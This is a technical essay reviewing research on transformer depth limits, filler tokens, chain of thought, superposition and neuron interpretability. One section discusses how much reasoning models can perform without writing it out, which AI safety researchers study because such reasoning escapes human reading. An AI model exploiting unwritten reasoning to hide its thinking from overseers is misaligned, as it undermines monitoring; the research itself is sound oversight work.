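The proof models the forward pass as communication among players in a line, each holding one stretch of the prompt. Each layer is one round. A player sends its queries to the players before it. For each head, they reply with the sum of their values weighted by the unnormalised attention weights, and the sum of those weights. With H heads of d entries at p bits each, a reply takes at most 2Hdp bits for every token the asking player holds. Between rounds, the players may compute any function of what they know, so the proof covers MLPs of any size. Because of the causal mask, players keep the replies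 they receive but not the queries that later players sent them.

In this setup the heads' dimensions add up to the width of the residual stream, so Hdp is the number of bits in one residual vector, which is 65,536 for Llama-3.1-8B.

The task is a chain of table lookups. The prompt contains L tables z₁ to z_L, then a starting value i₀, and finally a query with parts w₁ to w_(L−1). The model has to compute

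i₁ = z₁(i₀), i₂ = z₂(w₁, i₁), …, i_L = z_L(w_(L−1), i_(L−1))

The tables appear in reverse order, so the longest one, which is needed last, comes first. Its positions can't attend to the other tables, the starting value or the query, so the model can't compute there which entry will matter. A model with L + 1 layers can solve the task. In its first layer, it copies the starting value to the last position, and in each later layer it looks up one table. It needs only a constant number of heads and a width that grows as a power of log n, where n is the prompt length.

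According to the theorem, a decoder-only transformer with L layers can't solve the task if

Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

The proof shows that such short messages leave the last position with too little information about the longest table. A reply of b bits can take at most 2^b values, so at least a 1/2^b fraction of a table's possible versions must lead to the same reply. Chen and colleagues keep only those versions and repeat this for every round. Later queries could depend on what the players have already learned, so the proof proceeds by induction. After ℓ rounds, the players after table ℓ can't yet distinguish its remaining versions, so their next queries are the same for all of them. After L rounds, the set of versions of the last table that produce identical messages is still so large that two of them must differ in an entry that some query asks for. The transformer gives the same answer for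 both, so it is wrong about at least one.

With one layer and a million tokens, the threshold is about 2.4, so the theorem rules out only models whose vectors have one or two bits. For a one-layer model, the threshold reaches 65,536 bits only when the prompt is 2^256 tokens long, or about 10^77. With two layers and a million tokens, it drops to 1.06. The theorem therefore puts no limit on any real model. It describes how model size must grow with the prompt length n. An L-layer model must grow as a power of n, while a model with one more layer needs to grow only as a power of log n.

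In *Every Bit Counts*, Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman (2026) call this the only lower bound for multi-layer transformers that does not rely on an unproven conjecture. They note that the proof depends on the causal mask. Chen and colleagues point out that without the mask, about log L layers are enough for the same task.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Most other results compare transformers with circuits made of simple logic gates. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys this work. The central class, TC0, contains the problems that circuits can solve in a fixed number of stages, however long the input is. Each stage can contain many gates, as long as the total grows no faster than some power of the input length, and each gate can read any number of earlier results. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if more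 than half of its inputs are 1.

A transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0, provided its numbers have about log n bits for an input of n tokens. The averaging in attention is the hardest part of a layer for a circuit to compute, and majority gates can do it in a fixed number of stages. Extra width doesn't let the model solve problems outside TC0 unless the width grows faster than every power of n.

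This limit covers more realistic models than the theorem of Chen and colleagues, but it depends on the unproven assumption that P is larger than TC0. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as some power of n. Researchers believe that P contains much more than TC0, but Kolaitis and Sengupta list whether the two are equal as an open question. If they were equal, fixed depth would be much less of a restriction.

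### Reaching further by doubling

Suppose a model gets a list of direct flights between n cities and has to decide whether a traveller can get from one given city to another. This is the graph connectivity problem, which is probably outside TC0. Following the flights one at a time could take n − 1 steps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, showed that a transformer can do it with far fewer layers by doubling the length of the journeys it considers. Let B_ℓ(i, j) be true if at most 2^ℓ flights are enough to get from city i to city j. Then

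B_(ℓ+1)(i, j) is true if B_ℓ(i, k) and B_ℓ(k, j) are both true for some city k.

Seven rounds are enough for 128 cities. The transformer uses two layers per round. In the first, a position set aside for the triple (i, k, j) reads the results for the pairs (i, k) and (k, j). In the second, the position for the pair (i, j) checks whether any k worked. Another 18 layers prepare the input and read off the answer, for a total of 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers. The method can therefore handle 128 cities with 32 layers, the depth of Llama-3.1-8B, and 2.1 billion with 80.

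Those figures count only layers. The method also needs n³ blank positions to hold the triples, which is about 2 million for 128 cities and 10^28 for 2.1 billion. Some of its heads also ignore the causal mask, unlike those in an ordinary language model. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them.

Merrill and Sabharwal tested what training finds on a related problem, keeping track of five objects through a sequence of shuffles. They trained models on 100 million sequences and recorded the longest sequence that the best model of each size could follow with at least 95 percent accuracy. For models of width 512, the number of layers needed was close to

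4.8 × log₂(length) − 15.8

By this formula, a six-layer model can follow about 23 shuffles and a 24-layer model about 310. Each doubling of the six-layer model's width added only about seven shuffles. If that trend continued, six layers would need a width of around 2^49 to match the 24-layer model. That is far beyond the largest width tested, 1,024, but adding layers clearly helped more than adding width within the tested range too.

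The paper's theoretical construction for this kind of problem uses 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers, so doubling the length requires four more layers, compared with 4.8 in the trained models. With 32 layers, it can handle up to 64 tokens. The figure in the paper's introduction is 107, but that leaves out the rounding up.

### Blank tokens as extra workspace

Some researchers give a model more positions by adding tokens with no content, such as a row of dots, before it answers. In *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, London and Kanade (2025) construct a transformer in which each of these blank tokens represents one gate or one wire of a circuit. One layer copies earlier results onto the wires and the next combines them at the gates, so each stage of the circuit takes two layers. More blank tokens make room for more gates per stage, but the number of stages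 still depends on the number of layers.

London and Kanade also proved, without relying on any unproven assumption, that blank tokens can't fully replace depth. At fixed numerical precision, for any given number of layers, some deeper transformer can solve problems that transformers with that many layers can't, even if the number of blank tokens is allowed to grow as any power of n. In an experiment, two-layer models learned to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones when they had blank tokens, and apparently couldn't learn it without them. Blank tokens can therefore help shallow models on problems that don't need long chains.

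Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) that a transformer of fixed depth, given enough blank tokens, can solve exactly the problems in TC0. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), Svete, Merrill and colleagues found that once each vector has on the order of log n bits, enough to tell the positions apart, extra width doesn't enlarge the set of solvable problems, because the model can spread its work over more positions. Precision helps only up to about log n bits per number, while additional depth continues to help. These results describe how resources scale with input length, though, and a real model with a fixed number of positions may still benefit from wider vectors.

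Large models can benefit somewhat from filler tokens without special training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve*, Ryan Greenblatt had models answer 907 competition problems without writing out any working. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 45 percent right. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the problem raised this to 51 percent, as did adding 300 words of meaningless Latin or stating the problem five times. Repetition may help partly because the causal mask prevents early tokens in the first copy from attending to the question at the end, while every token in the second copy can attend to the whole problem.

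The effect of filler varies between models. On generated arithmetic problems, it made no significant difference to GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek-V3. It lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 53 to 32 percent, although repeating the problem raised the score to 68 percent. Even Opus 4.5 gained little from filler compared with written reasoning. With up to 12,000 tokens of written reasoning, it solved 91 percent of the competition problems.

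### Written tokens and loops as extra depth

A model can get past the limit on route length by writing out its reasoning, known as chain of thought, because each written token takes some information from the top layer back to the bottom one. In Llama-3.1-8B, a hundred written tokens extend the longest possible route from 32 layers to more than 3,000. Chen and colleagues show that a single-layer transformer can solve their lookup task if it writes down the result of each step.

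A written token passes only about 17 bits back to the first layer, which explains why writing a few tokens doesn't add much in theory. With a fixed vocabulary of V tokens and an input of length n, there are V^(log n) possible texts of log n tokens, which is only a power of n. A circuit can check all of them in parallel, so a transformer that writes only log n tokens stays within TC0.

Another way to add depth is looping, which runs the same block of layers several times without adding weights. Each repeat passes on the whole vector at every position, rather than the single token a model adds when it writes out a step. That may be why log n repeats are enough to solve graph connectivity when log n written tokens probably are not.

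The table gives the main results from these papers for transformers with a fixed set of layers and about log n bits per number. TC1 is like TC0 but allows the number of stages to grow in proportion to log n.

| What the transformer gets | Problems it can solve |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | Only problems in TC0 |
| Width that grows as a power of n | Only problems in TC0 |
| Blank tokens, up to a power of n | Exactly TC0 |
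| About log n written tokens | Only problems in TC0 |
| Blank tokens and about log n loops | Exactly TC1, including graph connectivity |
| Written tokens, up to a power of n | Exactly P |

Some researchers have tried to give models the extra depth that comes from writing out their reasoning, without reducing each result to a token. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes Coconut, a version of GPT-2 that feeds its final activation directly back into the first layer. It almost always did better than a GPT-2 model trained to write out its reasoning, though both were 98.8 percent accurate on one logic test.

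### How much of their depth trained models use

These results all concern what a transformer could do with the best possible weights. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) examined how trained models use their layers, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80. They skipped one layer at a time while the model processed the first part of a text, and measured how much this changed the computation at later positions. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model often changed it a lot, but skipping one in the second half had almost no effect, apart from a few layers at the very top. Layers in the second half did matter for predicting the next token at their own position.

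This division of labour partly follows from the architecture. A result from layer 70 is available only to the last ten layers at later positions, so a model gains little by computing reusable results that high up. But the late layers also depended little on one another at the same position, which the architecture doesn't explain. Csordás and colleagues conclude that these layers mostly make separate small adjustments to the prediction. If so, the residual stream has to hold everything they need at once, and the researchers suggest its width may be an important bottleneck.

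Csordás and colleagues also checked whether models use more layers for harder problems. They calculated a depth score, an average of the layer numbers weighted by each layer's effect on later positions. The score didn't rise with the difficulty of maths problems or with the number of facts the model had to connect to answer a question. In individual arithmetic examples, the model didn't keep using the numbers needed for later steps into higher layers than the numbers needed for earlier steps.

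The evidence for this is fairly thin. The depth score used 20 examples per level of difficulty, and most of the layer-skipping results come from ten maths problems. A model that can't solve a hard problem in one pass would also show no deeper computation on it. The maths datasets also come with worked solutions, and if the test texts included these, each token would need only a short step from the text before it, even in a hard problem. Still, models need many of their layers for maths. Csordás and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing half of a network's layers barely affected scores on a broad knowledge test but hurt performance on maths.

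Adding layers to a model also doesn't necessarily give it new kinds of steps. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the activations of the 14-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 model from those of the 1.5-billion-weight version. The best predictor of each layer in the larger model was the smaller model's layer at the same relative depth. The larger model therefore seems to take similar steps in smaller increments. However, a linear map can miss new computation that occupies only a few directions, so some of the extra layers could still be computing something new.

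Small models trained from scratch on maths, by contrast, used higher layers for later steps, especially when they reused the same layers repeatedly and weren't trained to predict the questions. The transformer architecture therefore doesn't prevent a model from using more depth for longer problems. Training on general text may do little to encourage this, though the evidence here is a handful of examples from models with 244 million weights.

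### What models can solve without writing

AI safety researchers care how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down, because nobody can read that reasoning. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes estimating, before training starts, how many steps of this unwritten reasoning a system can perform in sequence, based on its architecture, training recipe and planned use. The estimate is a limit on what the system could do and doesn't measure how well it uses those steps.

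In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on questions from 43 benchmarks without letting them write any reasoning before the answer. GPT-5.5 had a 50 percent success rate on questions that take people about three minutes. This time has doubled about once a year since 2019, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. If the trend continued, the time would reach about 25 minutes by 2030. The three-minute figure is rough because Claude Opus 4.7 estimated many of the human times. The researchers treat their results as a lower bound, because a model used to reasoning in writing may do worse when it has to answer at once.

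Measured another way, GPT-5.5 had a 50 percent success rate on questions for which o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, needed about 1,500 tokens of written reasoning. This doesn't mean it performed 1,500 steps in a row without writing, because much of a written solution is wording, checking and recall. A large model can also do many small calculations in parallel, or remember a result that a smaller one has to derive.

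For the same reason, the yearly doubling needn't mean that models perform longer chains of steps. On software tasks where models can write out their reasoning, the time horizon has doubled about every 182 days, roughly twice as fast. The two trends separated after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues attribute most of the progress since then to written reasoning.

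## How superposition fits many features into one vector

A residual stream of width d has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, so superposition always involves some overlap. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the overlaps can be very small.

### How much random directions overlap

The dot product of two random unit vectors in d dimensions is usually small when d is large. Rotating the space doesn't change the dot product, so we can turn it until the first vector lies along the first axis. The dot product is then the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to one, so each square averages 1/d, and the dot product is typically about 1/√d in size, positive as often as negative. At a width of 4,096, as in Llama-3.1-8B, this is 1/64, or about 0.016.

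Large overlaps are very rare. The chance that two random unit vectors overlap by more than ε, in either direction, is at most 2e^(−dε²/2). A set of m vectors has about m²/2 pairs, so on average fewer than m²e^(−dε²/2) pairs exceed ε. That average is below one, and some set with no such pair must therefore exist, if

m < e^(dε²/4)

For d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, this allows about 28,000 directions. Doubling ε to 0.2 allows about 6 × 10^17.

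The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, from 1984, generalizes this result. A linear map can take any m points into a space whose dimension is roughly proportional to ln(m)/ε², while preserving all the distances between them to within a relative error of ε. Vectors that start at right angles stay nearly at right angles.

The lemma limits the overlap between each pair of feature directions, but a layer that reads one feature also picks up its overlaps with all the other active features. Suppose k features are active, each with strength 1, and the activation is the sum of their directions. The activation's dot product with one feature's direction is 1 if that feature is active and 0 if it isn't, plus interference from the others. The interference is a sum of about k random terms of size 1/√d. Their signs differ, so they partly cancel, and the sum is typically about √(k/d) in size.

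Inactive features add nothing to this sum, so superposition depends on sparsity (only a few features being active at a time). With 20 active features at a width of 4,096, the interference is about 0.07. If 1 percent of a million features were active at the same width, it would be about 1.6, too large for the signal of 1 to be read reliably.

### A vector with a million possible features

A worked example shows how much a vector can convey in this way. Assume that the directions are random, that each feature is either on with strength 1 or off, and that a layer counts a feature as on if the dot product is above 1/2. The layer makes a mistake when interference of typical size √(k/d) pushes the result across the threshold, and the chance of this is below e^(−d/(8k)). With m possible features, the expected number of mistakes per vector is below one if

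k < d / (8 ln m)

For d = 4,096 and a million features, the limit is 37 active features at once. The typical size of the interference is 0.095, and the threshold is more than five times that. The bound is conservative, since assuming normally distributed interference gives only about 0.07 mistakes per vector at this limit.

There are about 2^594 ways to choose 37 features from a million, so the choice conveys about 594 bits. That is 0.9 percent of the vector's nominal capacity of 65,536 bits.

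A larger dictionary hardly changes this figure. With a billion possible features, the limit falls to 24 active ones, which convey about 640 bits. Choosing k features from m conveys at most k log₂ m bits, and putting the limit on k into this expression gives

d / (8 ln 2) ≈ 0.18 d

or 739 bits for any number of features. Superposition therefore vastly increases the range of things a vector can represent, while the amount it conveys at any one time stays proportional to the width.

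Kuratov and colleagues recovered 4,900 bits from a single vector, eight times as many as in this example. But their model could use all its layers to read the vector, while the example allows one dot product and one threshold per feature. The limit of 37 is at least of the same order as the roughly 25 Jacobian-lens directions found active at once in middle-layer activations.

### Better readers and better directions

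The simple threshold treats every other active feature as noise, although much of that noise is predictable. Identifying a few features and subtracting their contributions makes it possible to read the rest more accurately. Mathematicians call the study of this kind of recovery compressed sensing. By standard results for its step-by-step methods, the limit is near d/(2 ln m), which is 148 active features in the example, or about 2,100 bits. But the rounds of subtracting and rereading must happen in sequence, so a transformer would need several layers to do them.

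One might expect training to find much better directions than random ones. On average, it can't. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use a bound from 1974, according to which the largest overlap among m unit vectors in d dimensions is at least

κ = √((m − d) / (d(m − 1)))

The same bound holds for the root-mean-square overlap. For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, κ² is only 0.4 percent below 1/d, the mean squared overlap of random directions, so even the best possible arrangement has almost as much average interference as a random one.

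Training can determine which features overlap. Two features that are often active together can get directions at right angles, while features that never occur in the same text can share a direction without interfering with each other. Common features can also be given directions that overlap less with other features than those of rare ones. How much this helps depends on the statistics of the text, which the random example leaves out.

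### What small networks do

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to see whether they would make use of overlapping directions. They knew of no earlier work that had unambiguously shown this happening in a neural network. Each network compressed a list x of feature values into a shorter vector h and then tried to restore the list:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

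The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. In the data, each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1.

Without the ReLU, a network with d dimensions learned only the d most important features. With it, the result depended on how often the features were active. If they were nearly always active, the network again represented the most important ones at right angles and left out the rest. But when five equally important features were each active 5 percent of the time, the network fitted all of them into two dimensions, with their directions forming a regular pentagon.

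The smallest case has two features and one dimension. The network can store the first feature as a positive number and the second as a negative one. When only the first is active, the output for the second is negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero. Errors arise only when both are active, because the two numbers partly cancel, so rarer features cause fewer errors.

If each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other, sharing the dimension gives an average squared error of p²/3. Ignoring one feature gives p/3 − p²/4, if the bias b supplies that feature's average value. At p = 0.05, ignoring one feature gives about 19 times as much error as sharing. In this simple comparison, sharing gives more error only if p is above 4/7. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks also switched abruptly between the two solutions as the features' sparsity and importance changed.

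They measured each feature's share of the space with a quantity called its dimensionality:

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

Here, W_i is the feature's direction and Ŵ_i is the same direction scaled to length one. A feature with a dimension to itself has D = 1, and two features that share a dimension by pointing in opposite directions have D = 1/2 each. In networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the values of D clustered at fractions that correspond to regular shapes, such as 3/4 for a tetrahedron, 2/3 for a triangle and 2/5 for a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues thought this pattern might be "too elegant to be true" of real networks and at least partly a peculiarity of the toy model.

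Doubling the number of dimensions in these networks only doubled the number of features they learned, although the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially. When each feature has a fixed chance of being active, doubling the number of features also doubles the average number active at once, and interference depends on k/d, the ratio of active features to dimensions. Interference can therefore limit the number of features long before the network runs out of nearly orthogonal directions.

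### Superposition and the benefit of width

Liu and colleagues used almost the same toy model to study how the loss falls as a network gets wider. In their data, some features were much more common than others. They controlled how many features the network stored by adjusting weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks weights.

With strong weight decay, the network stored only the most common features, and its loss came from the ones it left out. How much extra width reduced the loss then depended heavily on the data. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss should fall as 1/d^(α−1), where d is the width, and in the experiments it roughly did. When the setting encouraged weights to grow instead, the network stored all the features with some overlap. The loss then fell as 1/d for a wide range of frequency distributions, because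 squared overlaps shrink as 1/d. It fell faster when the data had a few very common features and many very rare ones.

They then looked for the same pattern in GPT-2, OPT, Qwen and Pythia models with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. They treated each token as a feature and its row in the unembedding matrix as the feature's direction. The mean squared overlap between rows was roughly 1/d. Apart from a portion that extra width doesn't reduce, the loss fell as 1/d^(0.91 ± 0.04).

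The overlaps are weak evidence about training, since random rows would show the same 1/d pattern. But they confirm that the output directions are in superposition, which is unavoidable with 128,256 tokens in 4,096 dimensions unless the model leaves many tokens unrepresented. The result for the loss is harder to interpret because wider models also have more layers. Liu and colleagues suggest that the loss due to limited depth falls at a similar rate, but they did not measure it separately. Mak and Flanigan's experiment with different stream sizes better isolates the effect of width.

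One example of the harm interference does comes from a one-layer language model with a stream width of 256 and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. The direct path from input to output therefore contains about 16.8 million connections between tokens, but the embedding and unembedding matrices that set them have at most 2.1 million entries. The Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) reports that the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output.

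Usually it has little effect, because other parts of the model outweigh it. The note also covers connections through attention and through features extracted from the MLP. Removing the least influential 70 percent of all these connections raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Superposition had created many connections the model didn't need, but most did hardly any damage.

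### Estimating a model's tolerance from its embeddings

All these calculations need a value for how much overlap a model can tolerate. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, estimates it from the model's token embeddings. For every pair of tokens, Guha computes the cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two embeddings after scaling them to length one. Most of the similarities are near zero, while those between related tokens such as "cat" and "cats" form the right tail of the distribution. Guha sets the tolerance ε at the mean plus two standard deviations, roughly where the tail begins.

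Dozens of open models fell into two classes, one with ε above 0.2 and the other with ε below 0.1. In the first class, the average similarity was often far above zero, and nearly all the models use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Guha takes the high averages as evidence that these models don't use superposition in their embeddings. That may not follow, because adding the same vector to every embedding raises all the similarities, and later layers can learn to ignore a component that never changes.

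To turn ε into a number of directions, Guha started from the Johnson-Lindenstrauss formula in the form m ≤ e^(dε²/C). Llama 2 7B has a width of 4,096 and an ε of 0.0645. With C = 3.03, the value that best fitted random vectors, the formula allows 277 directions, although the model has 32,000 tokens. Guha concluded that training packs directions much more efficiently than chance does. To find out how tightly directions can fit, Guha then used gradient descent to spread up to 32,000 vectors as far apart as possible. A formula with m/d in place of m fitted the results well:

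m ≤ d × e^(dε²/C), with C ≈ 1.29

It makes sense that the ratio matters, since up to d vectors can have no overlap. A version with three more fitted constants gives about 40 million directions for Llama 2 7B.

The capacity formula assumes that no pair of embeddings overlaps by more than ε, but setting ε at two standard deviations leaves some pairs above it. If the similarities followed a normal distribution, about 12 million of the 512 million token pairs in Llama 2 7B would exceed ε. The model's 32,000 embeddings therefore don't meet the condition that gives the limit of 277, so comparing the two numbers doesn't show that training does better than chance.

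Similarities between random vectors have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d, so Guha's method gives ε = 2/√d whether there are a thousand vectors or a billion. The single-constant formula then gives a capacity of about 22d, or 90,000 directions at a width of 4,096. A billion random vectors would far exceed this supposed upper bound.

| Model | Width | Guha's ε | ε for random vectors | Guha's capacity estimate |
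|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.055 | 0.031 | 6.4 million |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 0.044 | 0.022 | 44 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 0.048 | 0.016 | 120 billion |
| Llama 2 70B | 8,192 | 0.100 | 0.022 | 8 quadrillion |

The two 70B models have the same width, but their estimates differ by a factor of almost 200 million. The estimates also depend heavily on the formula. For Llama 2 7B, the single-constant version gives 2.2 billion directions, 54 times as many as the longer version, although both fitted the experiments closely. Those experiments stopped at 32,000 vectors, so both figures are long extrapolations.

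Guha acknowledges that the threshold is a heuristic, that features may not follow the geometry of embeddings, and that the absolute numbers are unreliable, but still considers comparisons between models informative. Even that seems optimistic. Guha finds that wider models tend to have a smaller ε and suggests that their extra width may go toward cleaner separation rather than more capacity, but ε also falls with width for random vectors. Compared with that baseline, separation becomes less clean as the Llama 3.1 models grow, with ε rising from 1.8 to 2.0 to 3.1 times the random value.

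### Features that need more than one direction

So far, each feature has been a single direction with a strength, but some information fits this description badly. For example, a model could store the day of the week as a point on a circle in two dimensions, with the seven days evenly spaced. Moving forward by a day is then a rotation, and Sunday lies next to Monday.

An SAE might describe this circle as seven separate features. Neighbouring days would have an overlap of about 0.62, which is much larger than random directions typically have. The pentagon in the toy model looks similar, but its five features are unrelated and their overlaps cause errors. On the circle, the overlaps are useful because they show which days are close together. Counting the seven directions as seven features in superposition would overstate how much the model has packed in, since the two dimensions hold a single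 variable.

A quantity with many possible values, such as a length or a date, could similarly lie along a curve through several dimensions. Researchers have begun to study such shapes in language models, for example in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), from the Transformer Circuits Thread. When Elhage and colleagues proposed their account, they noted that a network can also store information in non-linear form and recover it over several layers, but they expected this to be inefficient. If curved features are common, a count of directions is a poor measure of how many things a model represents.

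### The case for reading neurons directly

Superposition became popular partly because it seemed to explain why individual neurons are hard to interpret. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity, which is what you would expect if a network represents more features than it has neurons. SAEs were meant to separate those features. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field had misread the evidence, some of which Cammarata had helped produce.

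The best-known example of superposition came from InceptionV1, an image model in which a car feature appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now reports that nothing later in the network uses that combination. Almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer had seemed interpretable. In a version with the same size and training data, but with an architecture changed to help deep layers learn, 99 to 100 percent of them were interpretable.

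Cammarata describes a pattern in language models called recursive generalisation, in which a neuron develops new uses from old ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might take these uses for an arbitrary mixture. Neurons in such models can have positive or negative activations, and each sign is called a "pole". From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job and another 7 percent have two related jobs. Cammarata stresses that these shares depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job.

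Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested related claims on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its many MLP blocks. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the chosen blocks to zero raised the loss by 2.9 percent. Most neurons had a single role or one that far outweighed the others, but some were polysemantic. Given a short written description of a neuron, a judge model could tell text that activates it from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This test is easy because the topic alone is often enough to tell the two apart. In a harder test, simulating the neuron's activations from its description undid 73 percent of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

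Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control behavior on a grammar task.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron adds the name "John". They found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. The John neuron does not count as such a case, although someone who looked only at its inputs might call it polysemantic.

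Together, these findings are good evidence against the view that most neurons are arbitrary mixtures that researchers have to untangle before they can study anything. The evidence is strongest for large activations. The many small ones are harder to describe.

### Clean neurons in a crowded stream

The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to several features. Each can occur without the other. For example, two features in a space with two neurons can lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons. Each neuron then responds to both features, although there are no more features than dimensions. Every neuron could also respond to only one feature while the vectors that the neurons write into the residual stream overlap, so removing polysemanticity would not remove superposition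 from the stream.

Each neuron in a transformer adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's current activation (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). If the model has more neurons than the stream has dimensions, some of these vectors have to overlap. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, so 458,752 vectors share 4,096 dimensions, or 112 per dimension. At most 4,096 of them can be at right angles to one another.

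The number of neurons alone doesn't prove that different features overlap, because many neurons could write the same thing. But to avoid all interference, the 458,752 vectors they write would have to line up with at most 4,096 perpendicular axes. That is hard to reconcile with a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, because neurons that promote particular tokens have to write towards those tokens' output directions, which already overlap.

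The number of neurons that matter at any one time is also large. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep for each token if the loss may rise by no more than 2.9 percent, as in the Goodfire study. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The largest model's residual stream has 5,376 dimensions, so by the top layer about 53 active neurons have written to the stream for each dimension.

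If these 286,000 outputs were independent features of equal strength in random directions, the interference would be about seven times as large as the signal, and a later layer could not detect which neurons had been active. Real outputs differ widely in strength, and many neurons probably produce similar outputs that add together. Later layers may therefore mostly read the combined output of many neurons. If so, the features in the stream need not correspond to individual neurons, even if each neuron is easy to interpret.

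In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects compression in the residual stream, where the need for it is much greater, but not in the neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would produce too much noise, and that the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the gain. If that is right, researchers can study what each layer writes by looking at its neurons, but they still need a way to separate overlapping directions to find out what the stream contains at a given point.

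## Computing with features that share dimensions

A model can store many features if their directions overlap little, but to compute a new feature, a layer also needs weights that select the right inputs and a nonlinear function that combines them. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues use the term computational superposition in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) for layers that compute more features than they have neurons. They expect more interference in this computation than in storage, because each neuron applies its nonlinear function to the signal and the interference together.

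### Many ANDs from few neurons

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a layer that receives m on/off features and computes the AND of every pair. For example, it would compute "in French and about cooking" from "in French" and "about cooking". A neuron can compute one AND as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 if both features are on and 0 otherwise. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons.

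The construction of Hänni and colleagues needs far fewer neurons because each one helps compute the AND of many pairs of features. A neuron adds up a group of features, subtracts 1 and applies the ReLU, so it is active only when at least two features in its group are on. A later layer reads the AND of A and B by averaging the neurons whose groups contain both.

Eight features are enough to see how this works. Place them at the corners of a cube and use 14 neurons, each with a group of four corners. The groups are the six faces, the six rectangles that join opposite edges, and the two sets of alternate corners. Any two corners then share three groups, and any three corners share exactly one. With at most two features on, the average for A and B is:

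| Features that are on | Average for A and B |
|---|---|
| A and B | 1 |
| A and C | 1/3 |
| C and D | 1/3 or 0 |
| One or none | 0 |

When A and C are on, only one of the three neurons for A and B also has C in its group, so the average is 1/3. A threshold of 1/2 therefore gives the right answer for all 28 pairs, with half as many neurons as pairs. The threshold fails when three features are on. If these are A, C and D, the average for A and B is 2/3, even though B is off.

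The saving grows with the number of features. Suppose 10,000 neurons each read a random 5 percent of 1,000 features. Any two features, A and B, then share about 25 neurons. If only A and C are on, about 5 percent of the neurons shared by A and B also read C, so the average output of those shared neurons is about 0.05. The 10,000 neurons can therefore approximate the results of 499,500 neurons, one for each pair of features, though they are less reliable for pairs that happen to share only a few neurons.

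To make such failures negligible, Hänni and colleagues have each of d neurons read each feature with probability log² m/√d. Two features then share about log⁴ m neurons, and keeping the error to at most ε takes on the order of log⁸ m/ε² neurons. That grows much more slowly than m², but for m = 1,000 features log⁸ m is already about 5 million, ten times the number of pairs, so the theorem doesn't show a saving at this size.

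It also assumes that every input feature has its own dimension. If the inputs are in superposition too, each neuron picks up interference from every feature it reads, and the width has to grow as a power of m. The theorem for a single layer gives √m, ignoring logarithmic factors, while the paper's abstract gives m^(2/3), the same as for deep networks.

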